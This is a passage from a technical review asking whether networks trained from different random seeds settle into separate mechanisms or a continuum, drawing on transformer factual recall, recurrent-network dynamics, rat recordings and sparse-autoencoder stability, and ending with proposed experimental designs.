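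A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues again restored the subject's information, but kept the most influential attention or MLP layers disrupted. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the recovery by 8% for attention and 84% for MLPs, compared with 31% and 70% in GPT-2 XL. By this measure, Qwen depends less on attention than GPT-2 does. A third test, which completely removed the outputs of several consecutive layers, again pointed to early attention in most Qwen models. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can get around a blocked attention layer. A model's apparent division between attention and MLPs depends heavily on the test used.

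Comparing these 17 models reveals little about the effect of seeds, because the models differ in size, design and training data. Some models also differed from the rest of their family. In the third test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 relied on early attention, unlike the other Llama models, but it also differed from them in size.

### No direct evidence across seeds

No published study seems to have retrained a model from several seeds and compared where the resulting models store facts, so the case for a continuum rests on theory and on studies of single models. Trott's comparison of Pythia seeds shows that previous-token heads can form in different places, but those heads move information and don't necessarily store facts.

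In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied when small transformers learn facts by training them with five seeds on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. The models first learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a while before they learned facts about individuals. During the pause, they developed the attention patterns needed to connect a person's name with the details. When the researchers gave a new model the finished patterns from the start, the pause disappeared. The published learning curves are averages over the five seeds and don't show where each model stored its facts.

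Seeds might differ widely in where they store individual facts even if the overall share stored in attention is similar. Suppose each of 1,024 facts independently has a 50% chance of being stored in attention and is otherwise stored in the MLP layers. Attention's share would be close to 50% in every seed, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, but any two seeds would store about half of the facts in different places. The distribution of shares across seeds would have a single narrow peak, so measuring how much the seeds differ would require comparing them fact by fact, as in an experiment proposed later.

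However, where one fact is stored may depend on where others are. If whichever part learns first comes to dominate, as seems to happen with the two attention layers in the sorting networks, small differences between seeds could produce two distinct groups of models, one storing most facts in attention and the other in MLP layers. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) suggests that some attention heads involved in recalling facts in OLMo-7B switched roles during pretraining, while the MLP layers were more stable. The division between attention and MLP layers may therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the seed.

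## Recurrent networks: distinct dynamics in some tasks, mixtures in others

There are no direct comparisons across seeds for factual recall, but neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks by the hundreds and thousands. They use these networks as models of how a brain might perform a task, so they need to know whether training finds one solution or many. They have found a few distinct kinds of dynamics in some tasks and continuous variation in others.

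### Fixed points, cycles and line attractors

A recurrent network carries forward a state, which is the list of its neurons' activities at one moment, and updates it with the same weights at every step. Reusing the weights can alone produce separate solutions. Suppose a single neuron has to quadruple its activity in two steps, multiplying it by a weight w each time. Then w² = 4, so w is either 2 or −2, and no value in between works. The activity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in the first case and from 1 to −2 to 4 in the second.

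The state of a network with two neurons is a point moving on a plane. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change without input. If nearby states move toward it, it is stable and can store a memory. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state goes around repeatedly. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. Nearby states return to the line but don't drift along it, so a position on the line can store a running total.

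A simple line attractor has two variables that change at the rates

dx/dt = k·y
dy/dt = −y.

Every state with y = 0 is a fixed point, so the x-axis is a line attractor. Suppose an input pulse adds p to x and q to y. Then y decays back to zero, which adds another kq to x along the way. In the end, x has changed by

p + kq.

With k = 0.6, p = 0.4 and q = 1, the pulse moves x by 0.4 immediately and by 1.0 in total. The pair (1, k) is called the selection vector because it determines how much each part of the input contributes to the total.

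### A few kinds of dynamics per task

The best-known case for distinct mechanisms comes from Turner, Dabholkar and Barak's *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. They first trained 10,000 randomly initialized two-neuron networks to move their state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10. Only the state at that time affected the score. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, and some had a limit cycle near it. In others, the state passed the target once and then decayed to zero.

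Some of these solutions had weights on one continuous surface, while others had weights in disconnected regions. The dynamics could also change in kind along the continuous surface at a bifurcation, where a tiny change in the weights changes which fixed points and cycles exist or whether they are stable. Networks can therefore use different kinds of dynamics even if their weights form a continuum.

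Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks. They counted two solutions as different if the networks' activity on the training inputs or their responses to inputs outside the training range differed qualitatively. To reduce each network's dynamics to a graph, they gave it the task's inputs and let it run for much longer than a normal trial. They merged any two resulting paths that came close together relative to how fast the state was moving. They then simplified the graph with a fixed set of rules and counted networks with the same final graph as one type.

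| Task | What the network has to do | Most common types | Share of networks | Networks left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | Wait as long after a second pulse as the time between the first two | 4 | 93% | about 28 |
| Interval discrimination | Report which of two intervals was longer | 4 | 88% | about 48 |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was stronger | 8 | 69% | about 124 |

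Some of these types behave differently when inputs fall outside the training range. In interval reproduction, one network timed the two intervals in different regions of its state space, while another used the same path for both. In the second network, the first pulse started a countdown from the longest training interval, and the second pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. Both networks did well in training, but when the second pulse came later than it ever had in training, the countdown network produced its output before that pulse arrived.

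Turner and colleagues do not describe the leftover networks, but the counts give a minimum number of further types. In delayed discrimination, the eight most common types cover about 276 networks, so the eighth can have at most 34. Rarer types can be no larger, so the other 124 networks must belong to at least four more types. That makes at least twelve types, many more than the "handful" that the paper reports. However, this task has more kinds of input and its graphs were less compressed, so some of the extra types may reflect minor differences.

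The number of types also depends on the method. A stricter threshold for merging paths keeps more detail and can split one type into several. In interval reproduction, the two most common types behaved similarly during the training intervals and differed only after the output pulse. Network size could also explain some of the variety, because the 400 networks had 20, 30, 40 or 50 neurons and the published counts combine all four sizes.

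Turner and colleagues conclude that the solutions are isolated in weight space. But they mapped the weights only for the two-neuron networks, and some of those solutions were connected. Their evidence for different kinds of dynamics is therefore stronger than their evidence for gaps between solutions in weight space.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a study of oscillating networks, also found that different initial weights led to structurally distinct solutions. It cites an earlier study in which networks trained on the same working-memory task stored information either in the timing of an oscillation or in the neurons' firing rates. Which kind of solution appeared depended on the training settings as well as the initial weights.

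### A task with variation only by degree

In context-dependent integration, the network receives two streams of evidence, and a context signal determines which one it should add up. All the networks that Turner and colleagues trained on this task formed an approximate line attractor to store the total. They varied considerably in their internal measurements and in their errors on unusual inputs, but only by degree. Most of these measurements were only weakly correlated with one another, so the networks did not vary along just one scale.

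Turner and colleagues speculate that this task differs because it requires an informative output throughout the trial, while their other three tasks require one only at the end. Later results make this explanation less likely. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, scored their networks only in the last 20 milliseconds of each trial and still found approximate line attractors. The need to keep a running total may matter more than when the network has to output it.

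Networks trained on another decision task also varied widely in accuracy, bias and reaction time. In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks with different initial weights to judge whether a rate of flashes or clicks was above a threshold. They split the networks into "fast" and "slow" groups at the average reaction time, so these groups are not clusters found in the data. Fast networks had more neurons that responded to both the type of stimulus and the choice. The correlation between the number of these neurons and reaction time was −0.45, as would be expected if networks varied by degree, but the paper reports no test for separate peaks.

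### Three ways to ignore irrelevant evidence

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for a continuum in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. They trained rats on a version of context-dependent integration. In each trial, a rat heard a 1.3-second train of randomly timed pulses, each from the left or right and with a high or low pitch. In one context, it had to turn toward the side with more pulses and ignore pitch. In the other, it had to judge whether high or low pulses were more common and ignore location, so the same sounds could require opposite responses in the two contexts.

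To solve the task, a pulse of location evidence must move the running total more when location is relevant than when it is not. In the two-variable example, the pulse's final effect is p + kq, and the difference between its effects in the two contexts is exactly

(change in p) + (average k × change in q) + (average q × change in k).

Each term is one way to solve the task:

- Direct input modulation changes the part of the input that lies along the line attractor, p.
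- Indirect input modulation changes the part at right angles to the line, q, which affects the total only later.
- Selection vector modulation leaves the input alone and changes how the network's own dynamics process it, through k.

Any one of the three can do the whole job, and so can a mixture. For example:

| Context | p | q | k | Final effect, p + kq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location relevant | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
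| Location irrelevant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first term is 0.4, the second is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the third is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. This network is 40% direct input modulation, 15% indirect input modulation and 45% selection vector modulation.

Pagan and colleagues showed that the same split works for any number of neurons. If s is the selection vector and i is the input vector, then

s_rel · i_rel − s_irr · i_irr = s̄ · Δi_∥ + s̄ · Δi_⊥ + Δs · ī.

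Here a bar means the average over the two contexts, Δ means the relevant context minus the irrelevant one, and Δi_∥ and Δi_⊥ are the parts of the input change along the line attractor and at right angles to it. The three percentages add up to 100, so each network has a place in a triangle whose corners are the three pure solutions. (If one term were negative, the network would fall outside the triangle.)

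The result depends on three assumptions: the network stores its total on a line attractor, its dynamics near the line are approximately linear, and the line points in the same direction in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues found support for the last assumption in rats, where the two directions differed by only 1.6 degrees on average. If the line rotates between contexts, there is a fourth term and the triangle becomes a tetrahedron.

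The proof that every such network combines the three solutions shows that no gap in the set of possible solutions forces networks into separate kinds. It does not show that trained networks form a continuum, because the formula is an algebraic identity and would hold even if every trained network were 100% one of the three solutions.

### Where trained networks and rats fall in the triangle

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 neurons from different random initial weights. All of them learned the task well, and they were concentrated near the selection vector corner. This looks more like one mechanism with some variation than a continuum spread across the triangle. But Pagan and colleagues could also build networks at any position in the triangle they chose by recalculating the input weights of trained networks, and these did the task just as well.

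Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, give this result as an example of the limits of retraining. They note that training favors simple solutions, and that on many neuroscience tasks different networks learn effectively the same minimal one. Varying the seed may then reveal little about what other solutions exist.

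A network's position in the triangle also depends on how researchers simplify its dynamics. An influential earlier study by Mante and colleagues concluded that trained networks use only selection vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues point out that this study approximated the equations for the neurons' summed inputs, which for this kind of network always attributes everything to the selection vector. The earlier method would therefore have placed every network at the same corner, however much the networks varied. Approximating the equations for the neurons' outputs instead made the other two terms visible.

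For the rats, Pagan and colleagues could not measure the selection vector directly, so they used timing. In the two-variable example, the difference between contexts at time t after a pulse is

(change in p) + (the other two terms) × (1 − e^(−t)).

Direct input modulation produces a difference immediately, while the other two solutions produce one gradually. In the 40/15/45 network, the difference starts at 0.4 and rises to 1.0. Pagan and colleagues estimated this curve from recordings of 3,495 neurons in seven rats and fitted a straight line to it. A flat line indicates direct input modulation, and a steeper one indicates more of the other two solutions. Because the difference builds up in the same way for both of those, the slope cannot distinguish them, so each animal's position in the triangle can be estimated along only one direction from the rat data.

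The slopes varied widely between rats, and a rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for pitch. A single brain therefore seems able to use different mixtures for two features of the same sound, much as one language model can use different circuits for variants of the same task.

The theory also predicts a link between these recordings and behavior. A rat that relies on direct input modulation should separate relevant from irrelevant pulses equally well at any point in the trial. With the other two solutions, the difference between relevant and irrelevant pulses takes time to build up, so the rat should separate them less well just before the decision than earlier in the trial. Pagan and colleagues measured this from the rats' choices and again summarized it as a slope, which should have the opposite sign to the neural slope. Across the seven rats and two features, the correlation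 between the two slopes was −0.73.

This is good evidence that the differences between rats are real, because we wouldn't expect noise in the recordings to correlate with noise in the choices. The researchers also used pulses from the first half of the trial for one measure and from the second half for the other. However, a correlation of −0.73 accounts for only about half of the variance, and some of the recordings were sparse, with 54 neurons from one rat compared with 2,047 from another.

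Pagan and colleagues describe the speed at which rats separate relevant from irrelevant evidence as varying smoothly from animal to animal. Seven rats are far too few to rule out separate peaks in the distribution, although behavior also varied considerably in a larger group of 18. Rats also differ in more than the equivalent of a random seed, so their variation is weak evidence about what retraining a network would produce. The networks in these results differed only in their random start, and they were bunched together while the rats were spread out.

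### Why connections limit the mixture

The two-variable example doesn't show how k changes between contexts. A trained network has fixed weights, and a context signal can change only how strongly each neuron responds. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is enough to change the selection vector.

They studied networks with low-rank connections. The rank is roughly the number of independent patterns through which neurons can influence one another. In a rank-one network of N neurons, the matrix of connections is

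J = m nᵀ / N,

so the neurons affect one another only through a single number, the match between their joint activity and the pattern n. Zhang and colleagues confirmed with a short proof that the selection vector of such a network always points along n, whatever the context does to individual neurons. A rank-one network can still do the task, but only by input modulation, a term that here covers both the direct and the indirect kind.

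Selection vector modulation needs at least one intermediate step. Suppose the input affects the running total directly with strength α, and also affects an intermediate pattern with strength β, which in turn affects the total with strength η. The whole effect is

α + βη.

If context changes η but not the input, it changes the selection vector. Zhang and colleagues built a family of rank-three networks in which context switches off α and η when the evidence is irrelevant. In these networks, input modulation contributes α and selection vector modulation contributes βη. Each contributes half of the total when α = 0.5, β = 1 and η = 0.5, and other parameter values can produce any other ratio of the two contributions.

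They also trained networks of 128 neurons without limiting the rank, using 20 strengths of a penalty on large weights and 100 networks for each. For every network they calculated the effective dimension of its connections,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_n²) / σ₁²,

where the σ values measure the strength of each independent pattern, starting with the strongest. It is 1 if one pattern dominates completely and higher if several matter. The share of selection vector modulation rose with effective dimension, with a rank correlation of 0.919. Their explanation is that a network with more patterns has more indirect routes from the input to the total. Context can change the selection vector at any later step of such a route, but it can change the input only at the first.

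Training settings therefore strongly affect where a network falls between the two mechanisms. A heavier penalty on weights lowers the effective dimension and pushes networks toward input modulation, so Pagan and colleagues' networks may be concentrated near the selection vector corner because of how they were trained. The correlation also pools networks trained with all 20 penalties, so comparing the 100 networks trained with any one penalty would show the seed's effect much more clearly.

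Zhang and colleagues showed that neural activity alone can't always identify a network's mechanism. They constructed two networks with the same activity, one using input modulation and the other selection vector modulation. Distinguishing the two requires some information about their connections or an experiment that disturbs them.

### Changing the cost instead of the seed

A continuous range of solutions can also come from changing what the network is optimized for. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied linear networks that must store a number and reproduce it after a delay τ. Many different weights do this perfectly. Among them, Qian and Pehlevan looked for the ones that minimize

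activity cost + λ × weight cost.

The activity cost is the total squared activity over time, and the weight cost is the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights. The number λ sets how much the weight cost counts relative to the activity cost.

When λ is large, the best network stores the number in one persistent pattern of activity, much like a line attractor. This needs only small weights, but the network has to stay active for the whole delay. When λ is small, the best network resembles a chain in which each pattern of activity drives and amplifies the next. Activity stays low for most of the delay and peaks around when the network must produce its output.

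For a simple chain of m patterns, the activity cost is roughly τ/m and the weight cost is roughly m³/τ². A longer chain saves activity but needs larger weights, and the best compromise has a length proportional to

λ^(−1/4) · τ^(3/4).

Reducing λ by a factor of 16 therefore doubles the length of the chain. When Qian and Pehlevan optimized the weights numerically, without assuming a simple chain, the number of patterns again grew steadily as λ fell.

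Long chains have the disadvantage of amplifying noise along with the signal. Qian and Pehlevan proved that the activity cost multiplied by a measure of sensitivity to noise is at least τ². A network at this limit that halves its activity cost must at least double its sensitivity to noise.

They then trained nonlinear networks to remember either +1 or −1. With a high λ, the networks stored the two values in separate stable fixed points. Below a critical λ, solutions with stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks relied on precisely timed bursts of activity instead. But the rank of their connections kept rising gradually as λ fell, so the same networks would look like a continuum if compared by rank and two distinct kinds if compared by their number of stable fixed points.

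These experiments compared values of λ, not seeds. Qian and Pehlevan averaged the ranks of the nonlinear networks over five seeds, so the results do not show how much networks with the same λ differ. Seeds might matter most near the critical value, where small differences in the initial weights could determine whether a network develops stable fixed points.

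## Experiments that could tell a continuum from separate modes

Few of the researchers cited above set out to test whether networks trained with different seeds fall into groups. To test this, researchers would train many networks that differ only in their seed, measure each with a continuous descriptor chosen in advance, and measure how much of the spread comes from the measuring tool. They would then test for separate peaks and, if they found any, change the training to find out what keeps them apart. Skipping a step can make a continuum look like separate modes or hide modes that exist.

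### Varying only the seed

If networks differ in their settings as well as their seeds, the settings can create clusters. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compared 200 image networks with the same architecture but different initial weights and learning rates. It measured how far apart each pair was by looking for combinations of neurons in one network whose activity closely tracked combinations in the other. By this measure, the networks formed five clusters, which matched their learning rates.

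Without a record of the learning rates, these five clusters would have looked like five modes. A second descriptor would not have corrected the mistake, because an earlier study that grouped networks by how well they tolerated the deletion of their filters found almost exactly the same groups. This agreement is good evidence that the groups are real, but not that the seed produced them. To find out what the seed does, we would have to compare networks trained at the same learning rate.

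Pooling networks of different sizes can also hide modes. Suppose the distribution of a measurement has two equal peaks at each of three sizes, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1. The peaks are at 0.1 and 0.5 for the smallest size, 0.3 and 0.7 for the middle one, and 0.5 and 0.9 for the largest. Each size has two clear modes, but the pooled distribution has one broad peak around 0.5.

Giving every network new initial weights and a new data order keeps the networks independent. To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, researchers could instead train one network on each combination of 15 sets of initial weights and 15 data orders. This gives 225 networks, but if the initial weights alone determine the mechanism, the sample contains only 15 independent outcomes. It would then have a 21% chance of missing a mechanism that appears in 10% of seeds.

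With n independent seeds, the chance of missing a mode that contains a fraction q of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten seeds, the number available for each size of Pythia, there is a 35% chance of missing a mode that 10% of networks fall into. Seeing such a mode at least once with 95% probability takes 29 seeds, compared with the 59 mentioned earlier for a 5% mode. But a single unusual network could be an accident of training, so it takes several similar ones to suggest a mode. Getting at least five networks from a mode with 95% probability takes 89 seeds for a 10% mode and 181 for a 5% mode.

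### Choosing the descriptor

The descriptor has to be continuous, because labels such as "counting" and "nesting" always divide networks into separate kinds. Researchers should also choose it before they see the results. If they try 20 unrelated descriptors on a population with no separate modes, and each has a 5% chance of falsely showing separate peaks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If they don't know in advance what to measure, they can choose a descriptor using half of the seeds and test it on the other half.

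A good descriptor gives the same value for networks that differ only in arbitrary ways. The combined effect of all the heads in a layer meets this requirement, but the index of the head that copies a token doesn't, because the order of the heads is arbitrary. To compare networks neuron by neuron, researchers first need to align them, as in the work on loss barriers. Some tasks also have symmetries. In modular addition, for example, relabeling the numbers can turn one set of frequencies into another, so it makes more sense to compare the 126 groups of equivalent sets than the 3,654 individual sets.

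### Noise from the measuring tool

Researchers often describe a network using a second trained model, which has its own seed. A common example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary of features, which are directions in a layer's activity, and approximates the activity on each input as a sum of a few of them. If SAEs trained on two networks give different descriptions, the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

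In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their initial weights. The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its pair was close enough both in what activated it and in what it added to the output. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

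So if someone trained one such SAE on each of two Pythia seeds and found that 42% of the features matched, this would not be evidence that the models differ, because two identical models would give the same number. Training more SAEs doesn't quickly solve the problem. With nine SAEs trained on one model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds, alongside how well the SAE reconstructs the activity.

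A larger experiment suggests that these differences come partly from how each SAE divides up the same activity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features appeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

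Unstable features were less active and mattered less to the model's predictions. Switching off four times as many of them did much less damage than switching off stable ones. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same set of directions in every SAE, just as two people can describe the same flat surface with axes drawn at different angles. Comparing the sets of directions would therefore be more reliable than comparing individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much of the model's activity as an ordinary SAE.

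Breaking down the weights instead of the activity doesn't avoid the problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They then repeated this with a different seed and found the closest match for each direction. The average similarity was 0.52 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score about 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set of pieces and suggest there may be a space of equally good ones.

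A method with no randomness can still find many explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and checked every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that each solved the task perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's activity, all of which passed a strict intervention test.

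Two researchers could therefore report different circuits for the same network and both be right by the usual criteria. For the same reason, a search that stops at the first valid circuit may make two seeds look different even if they learned the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues' networks were tiny, but the number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size in the range they tested.

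Running the tool several times on every network shows how much its results vary when the network stays the same. If two runs on the same network differ as much as runs on different networks, the experiment has not detected any effect of the model's seed. For methods that give a list of components, testing each network's list on the other networks also helps, with random components from the same layers as a control.

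*Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows why the control matters. Six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, and a search selected different heads in each. In one seed, removing four selected heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads in that layer made no difference. In another seed, the search selected four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But in that same seed, removing the first-layer heads selected in the other seed cut accuracy about as much, to 25%.

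The search may have missed part of the second seed's circuit, which would make the two seeds more alike than the lists suggest. Alternatively, removing any four first-layer heads might have damaged that model. The paper reports no first-layer control for that model, and a figure caption elsewhere describes such swaps as having no effect. The six lists of heads are therefore weak evidence for six different mechanisms.

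### How far apart two peaks have to be

Two distinct groups can still form a single peak. The sum of two equal bell curves has a valley at the midpoint only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that, so the sum can bend upward at the midpoint only if the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each mean.

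Even then, the valley between the peaks can be shallow. It is only 13% lower than the peaks when the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart, 36% lower at three, and 73% lower at four. The dip test therefore often misses two groups of 50 networks whose means are three standard deviations apart. A smaller group must be even farther away to form its own peak. If it contains 10% of the networks and has the same width as the other group, the means must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

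Noise from the tool makes both groups wider. Suppose two modes are at 0.3 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tool adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total standard deviation is

√(0.05² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.206.

The modes are now slightly less than two standard deviations apart, so their peaks merge into one. Averaging four runs of the tool halves its error and lowers the total standard deviation to 0.112. The modes are then 3.6 standard deviations apart, and the two peaks are easy to see in a large sample. When a descriptor is noisy, measuring each network more times can therefore be more useful than training more networks.

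### Why a t-SNE map is not a test

Researchers often look for groups with t-SNE, as Li and colleagues did for the parentheses networks. t-SNE converts each network's distances to the others into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer neighbors. It then arranges the networks on a flat map that reproduces those shares as closely as possible.

However, very different distances can give the same shares. Suppose the squared distance between two networks is 1 if they belong to the same group and 9 if they don't. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes these 1,001 and 1,009 but leaves the shares unchanged, because only differences between squared distances matter. Networks in different groups are then less than 0.5% further apart than networks in the same group, but the map still shows two tight clusters. This could easily happen with real networks if each had large quirks of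 its own and the groups differed only slightly.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with arbitrarily weak separation. The paper also gives an example of the opposite error, where data that divides easily into two groups, apart from one badly placed point, produces a shapeless blob. A t-SNE map can suggest what to measure, but the test for peaks has to use the original measurements.

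### How a continuum can produce two peaks

As the parentheses task suggested, accuracy can have two peaks even if the networks form a continuum. Log-odds show when this happens. If a network gives the correct answer with probability p, its log-odds are

L = log[p / (1 − p)],

which are 0 at p = 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Suppose that L follows a single bell curve across seeds, with mean 0, so that there are no separate kinds of network.

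Converting L back into accuracy squeezes values above about 3 or below about −3 into the ends of the scale. If the variance of L is more than 2, enough networks collect near the ends that the distribution of accuracy has two peaks. With a variance of 9, for example, 23% of networks have an accuracy above 90%, another 23% are below 10%, and about 11% are between 40% and 60%.

To see where the threshold of 2 comes from, we can look for the points where the distribution of accuracy is flat. These satisfy

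L / variance = tanh(L/2).

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1/2 at L = 0, and the left-hand side is a straight line with a slope of 1/variance. If the line is steeper than the curve at L = 0, they meet only there and there is one peak. If the line is shallower, which happens when the variance is above 2, they meet at three points, which correspond to two peaks and the valley between them.

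Loss is less easily misled, but not immune. The usual loss is −log p, which squeezes together only the successful networks. With a mean of 0, it always has a single peak. It can have two if the variance is above 4 and the mean is close to minus half the variance:

| Log-odds across seeds | Peaks in log-odds | Peaks in accuracy | Peaks in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
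| Mean 0, variance 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean −4.5, variance 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the low-loss peak comes from the roughly 7% of networks that favor the correct answer. In this model, the loss can have two peaks only if the mean log-odds are negative, so most networks must favor the wrong answer. But most of the six-layer question-formation networks succeeded, and their loss still had more than one peak. A single bell curve of log-odds is therefore a poor explanation for their split, although the comparison isn't exact because their loss is an average over many sentences.

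The simplest way to avoid the problem is to test the log-odds themselves. For Zhao and colleagues' networks, this would mean averaging each network's log-odds for the main auxiliary versus the first auxiliary over sentences, then applying the dip test to the averages.

Log-odds are only one possible scale, and stretching or squeezing any scale can create or remove peaks, so the number of peaks depends on the scale as well as the networks. An interval that contains no networks is stronger evidence of separate modes, because it stays empty however we stretch the scale. If there is no such gap, the best evidence comes from changing how we train the networks.

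### Following and forking training runs

If there are separate modes, each run should settle into one at some point in training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for such points by fitting a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of the weights, recorded at each checkpoint of many runs. The model assumes that every checkpoint is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The fitted model shows the paths that training takes between these states.

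Hu and colleagues trained a modular addition network and a standard image network with 40 seeds each. The modular addition runs took several routes through training, while the image runs all took the same one. This difference came from the training setup, not the task. When they added a normalization layer to the modular addition network and used smaller batches of data, all the runs took a single route and learned about 30 times faster. When they removed stabilizing parts from the image network, its runs split between two routes. Runs on one route took about 3,500 steps on average to reach a set accuracy, and runs on the other took about 7,300.

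These forks are not evidence of separate final mechanisms, because the routes in modular addition led to the same final state and differed mainly in how long they took. The method also assumes discrete states from the start, so it would divide even a smooth range of training histories into a few kinds. Its main use here is to suggest when runs begin to differ. Van der Wal and colleagues used it in a similar way to identify the two outliers among the Pythia seeds.

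A more direct test is to fork the runs deliberately. Researchers would save a run at several steps and continue each checkpoint many times with different data orders. They could then calculate how much of the final outcome each checkpoint has already determined:

R(t) = variance of the average outcomes of checkpoints at step t / variance of all outcomes.

This value is 0 if the outcome still depends entirely on chance later in training and 1 if the outcome is already settled. At step 0, it equals the share of the variance that comes from the initial weights.

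R(t) rises during training whether or not there are modes, so the important evidence is how the continuations of a single checkpoint are distributed. If there are two modes, continuations of a checkpoint that hasn't yet settled into either should cluster around two peaks, with few networks in between. If there is a continuum, the continuations should fill a range that is narrower for later checkpoints.

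### Training for longer

Longer training can show whether a group of networks is just learning more slowly. As explained for the Pythia models, seeds that learn the same circuit at different times look like two kinds if training stops too early. If the networks differ only in timing, the lower peak should shrink as training continues. If they form two stable modes, both peaks should remain, and networks between them should become rarer.

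But differences between networks can persist for a long time even if there are no separate modes. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image networks from initial weights of different overall sizes. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this range. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the range was only about 4 percentage points.

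Das and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights continuously and averaged over ten seeds, so these are not results about modes. They do show that networks can stay where they are because training is too gentle to move them. For plain gradient descent, Das and colleagues propose that the speed of forgetting depends on

(1 / batch size) × the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps.

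By this measure, one step at a learning rate ten times higher does as much as 100 steps at the lower rate. Extending training at a tiny learning rate may therefore add very little. It would be better to keep the usual rate and include some networks that should move, to check that movement is possible.

### Starting from hybrids

The most informative intervention is probably to start training from hybrids. To make them, researchers could train many networks with a temporary penalty that holds each one's descriptor at a chosen value, from 0.1 to 0.9, while it learns the task. They would then remove the penalty and continue training. They could instead start from networks on a low-loss path between two trained ones, but these aren't always blends, as was found with the BERT models, so researchers would need to check their descriptors first.

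If there are modes at 0.1 and 0.9, networks that start at 0.4 should tend to drift down and those at 0.6 should tend to drift up. If there is only one mechanism, they should all move toward the same value. If the mechanisms form a continuum, the networks should mostly stay where they started, apart from random movement.

Drift toward two values would be strong evidence for modes. The absence of drift is harder to interpret, because training barely changes a network with almost no loss. Hybrids might also be perfectly stable, but training from random weights might hardly ever produce them. The population would then have two modes because of something early in training. Combining this experiment with forked runs could distinguish the two cases.

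### Changing the data or the network's size

Researchers can also distinguish separate modes from a single mechanism or a continuum by changing the data or the size of the network, as long as they analyze each setting separately. Suppose that widening a network raises the average of a descriptor from 0.4 to 0.6. If there are modes at 0.2 and 0.8, the peaks can stay in place while the share of networks in the upper one rises from a third to two thirds. With a single mechanism or a continuum, the whole distribution should shift, and many networks will have values that were rare before.

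The two sorting mechanisms behave roughly like modes in this respect, because a small change in the scale of the initial weights greatly altered how often each one appeared. Moving peaks don't rule out modes, since a change in size can also alter each mechanism. The strongest evidence for modes would be a setting that greatly changes how often each mechanism appears but hardly moves the peaks.

### A worked example with factual recall

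Factual recall is a good test case because theory allows a continuum that nobody seems to have looked for across seeds. The experiment could use Nichani and colleagues' small transformer and their 1,024 facts. The attention layer and the MLP layer should each be large enough to store all the facts alone, so that the network doesn't need both. Two hundred networks, each with its own initial weights and data order, would very probably include at least five examples of a mode that occurs in 5% of networks.

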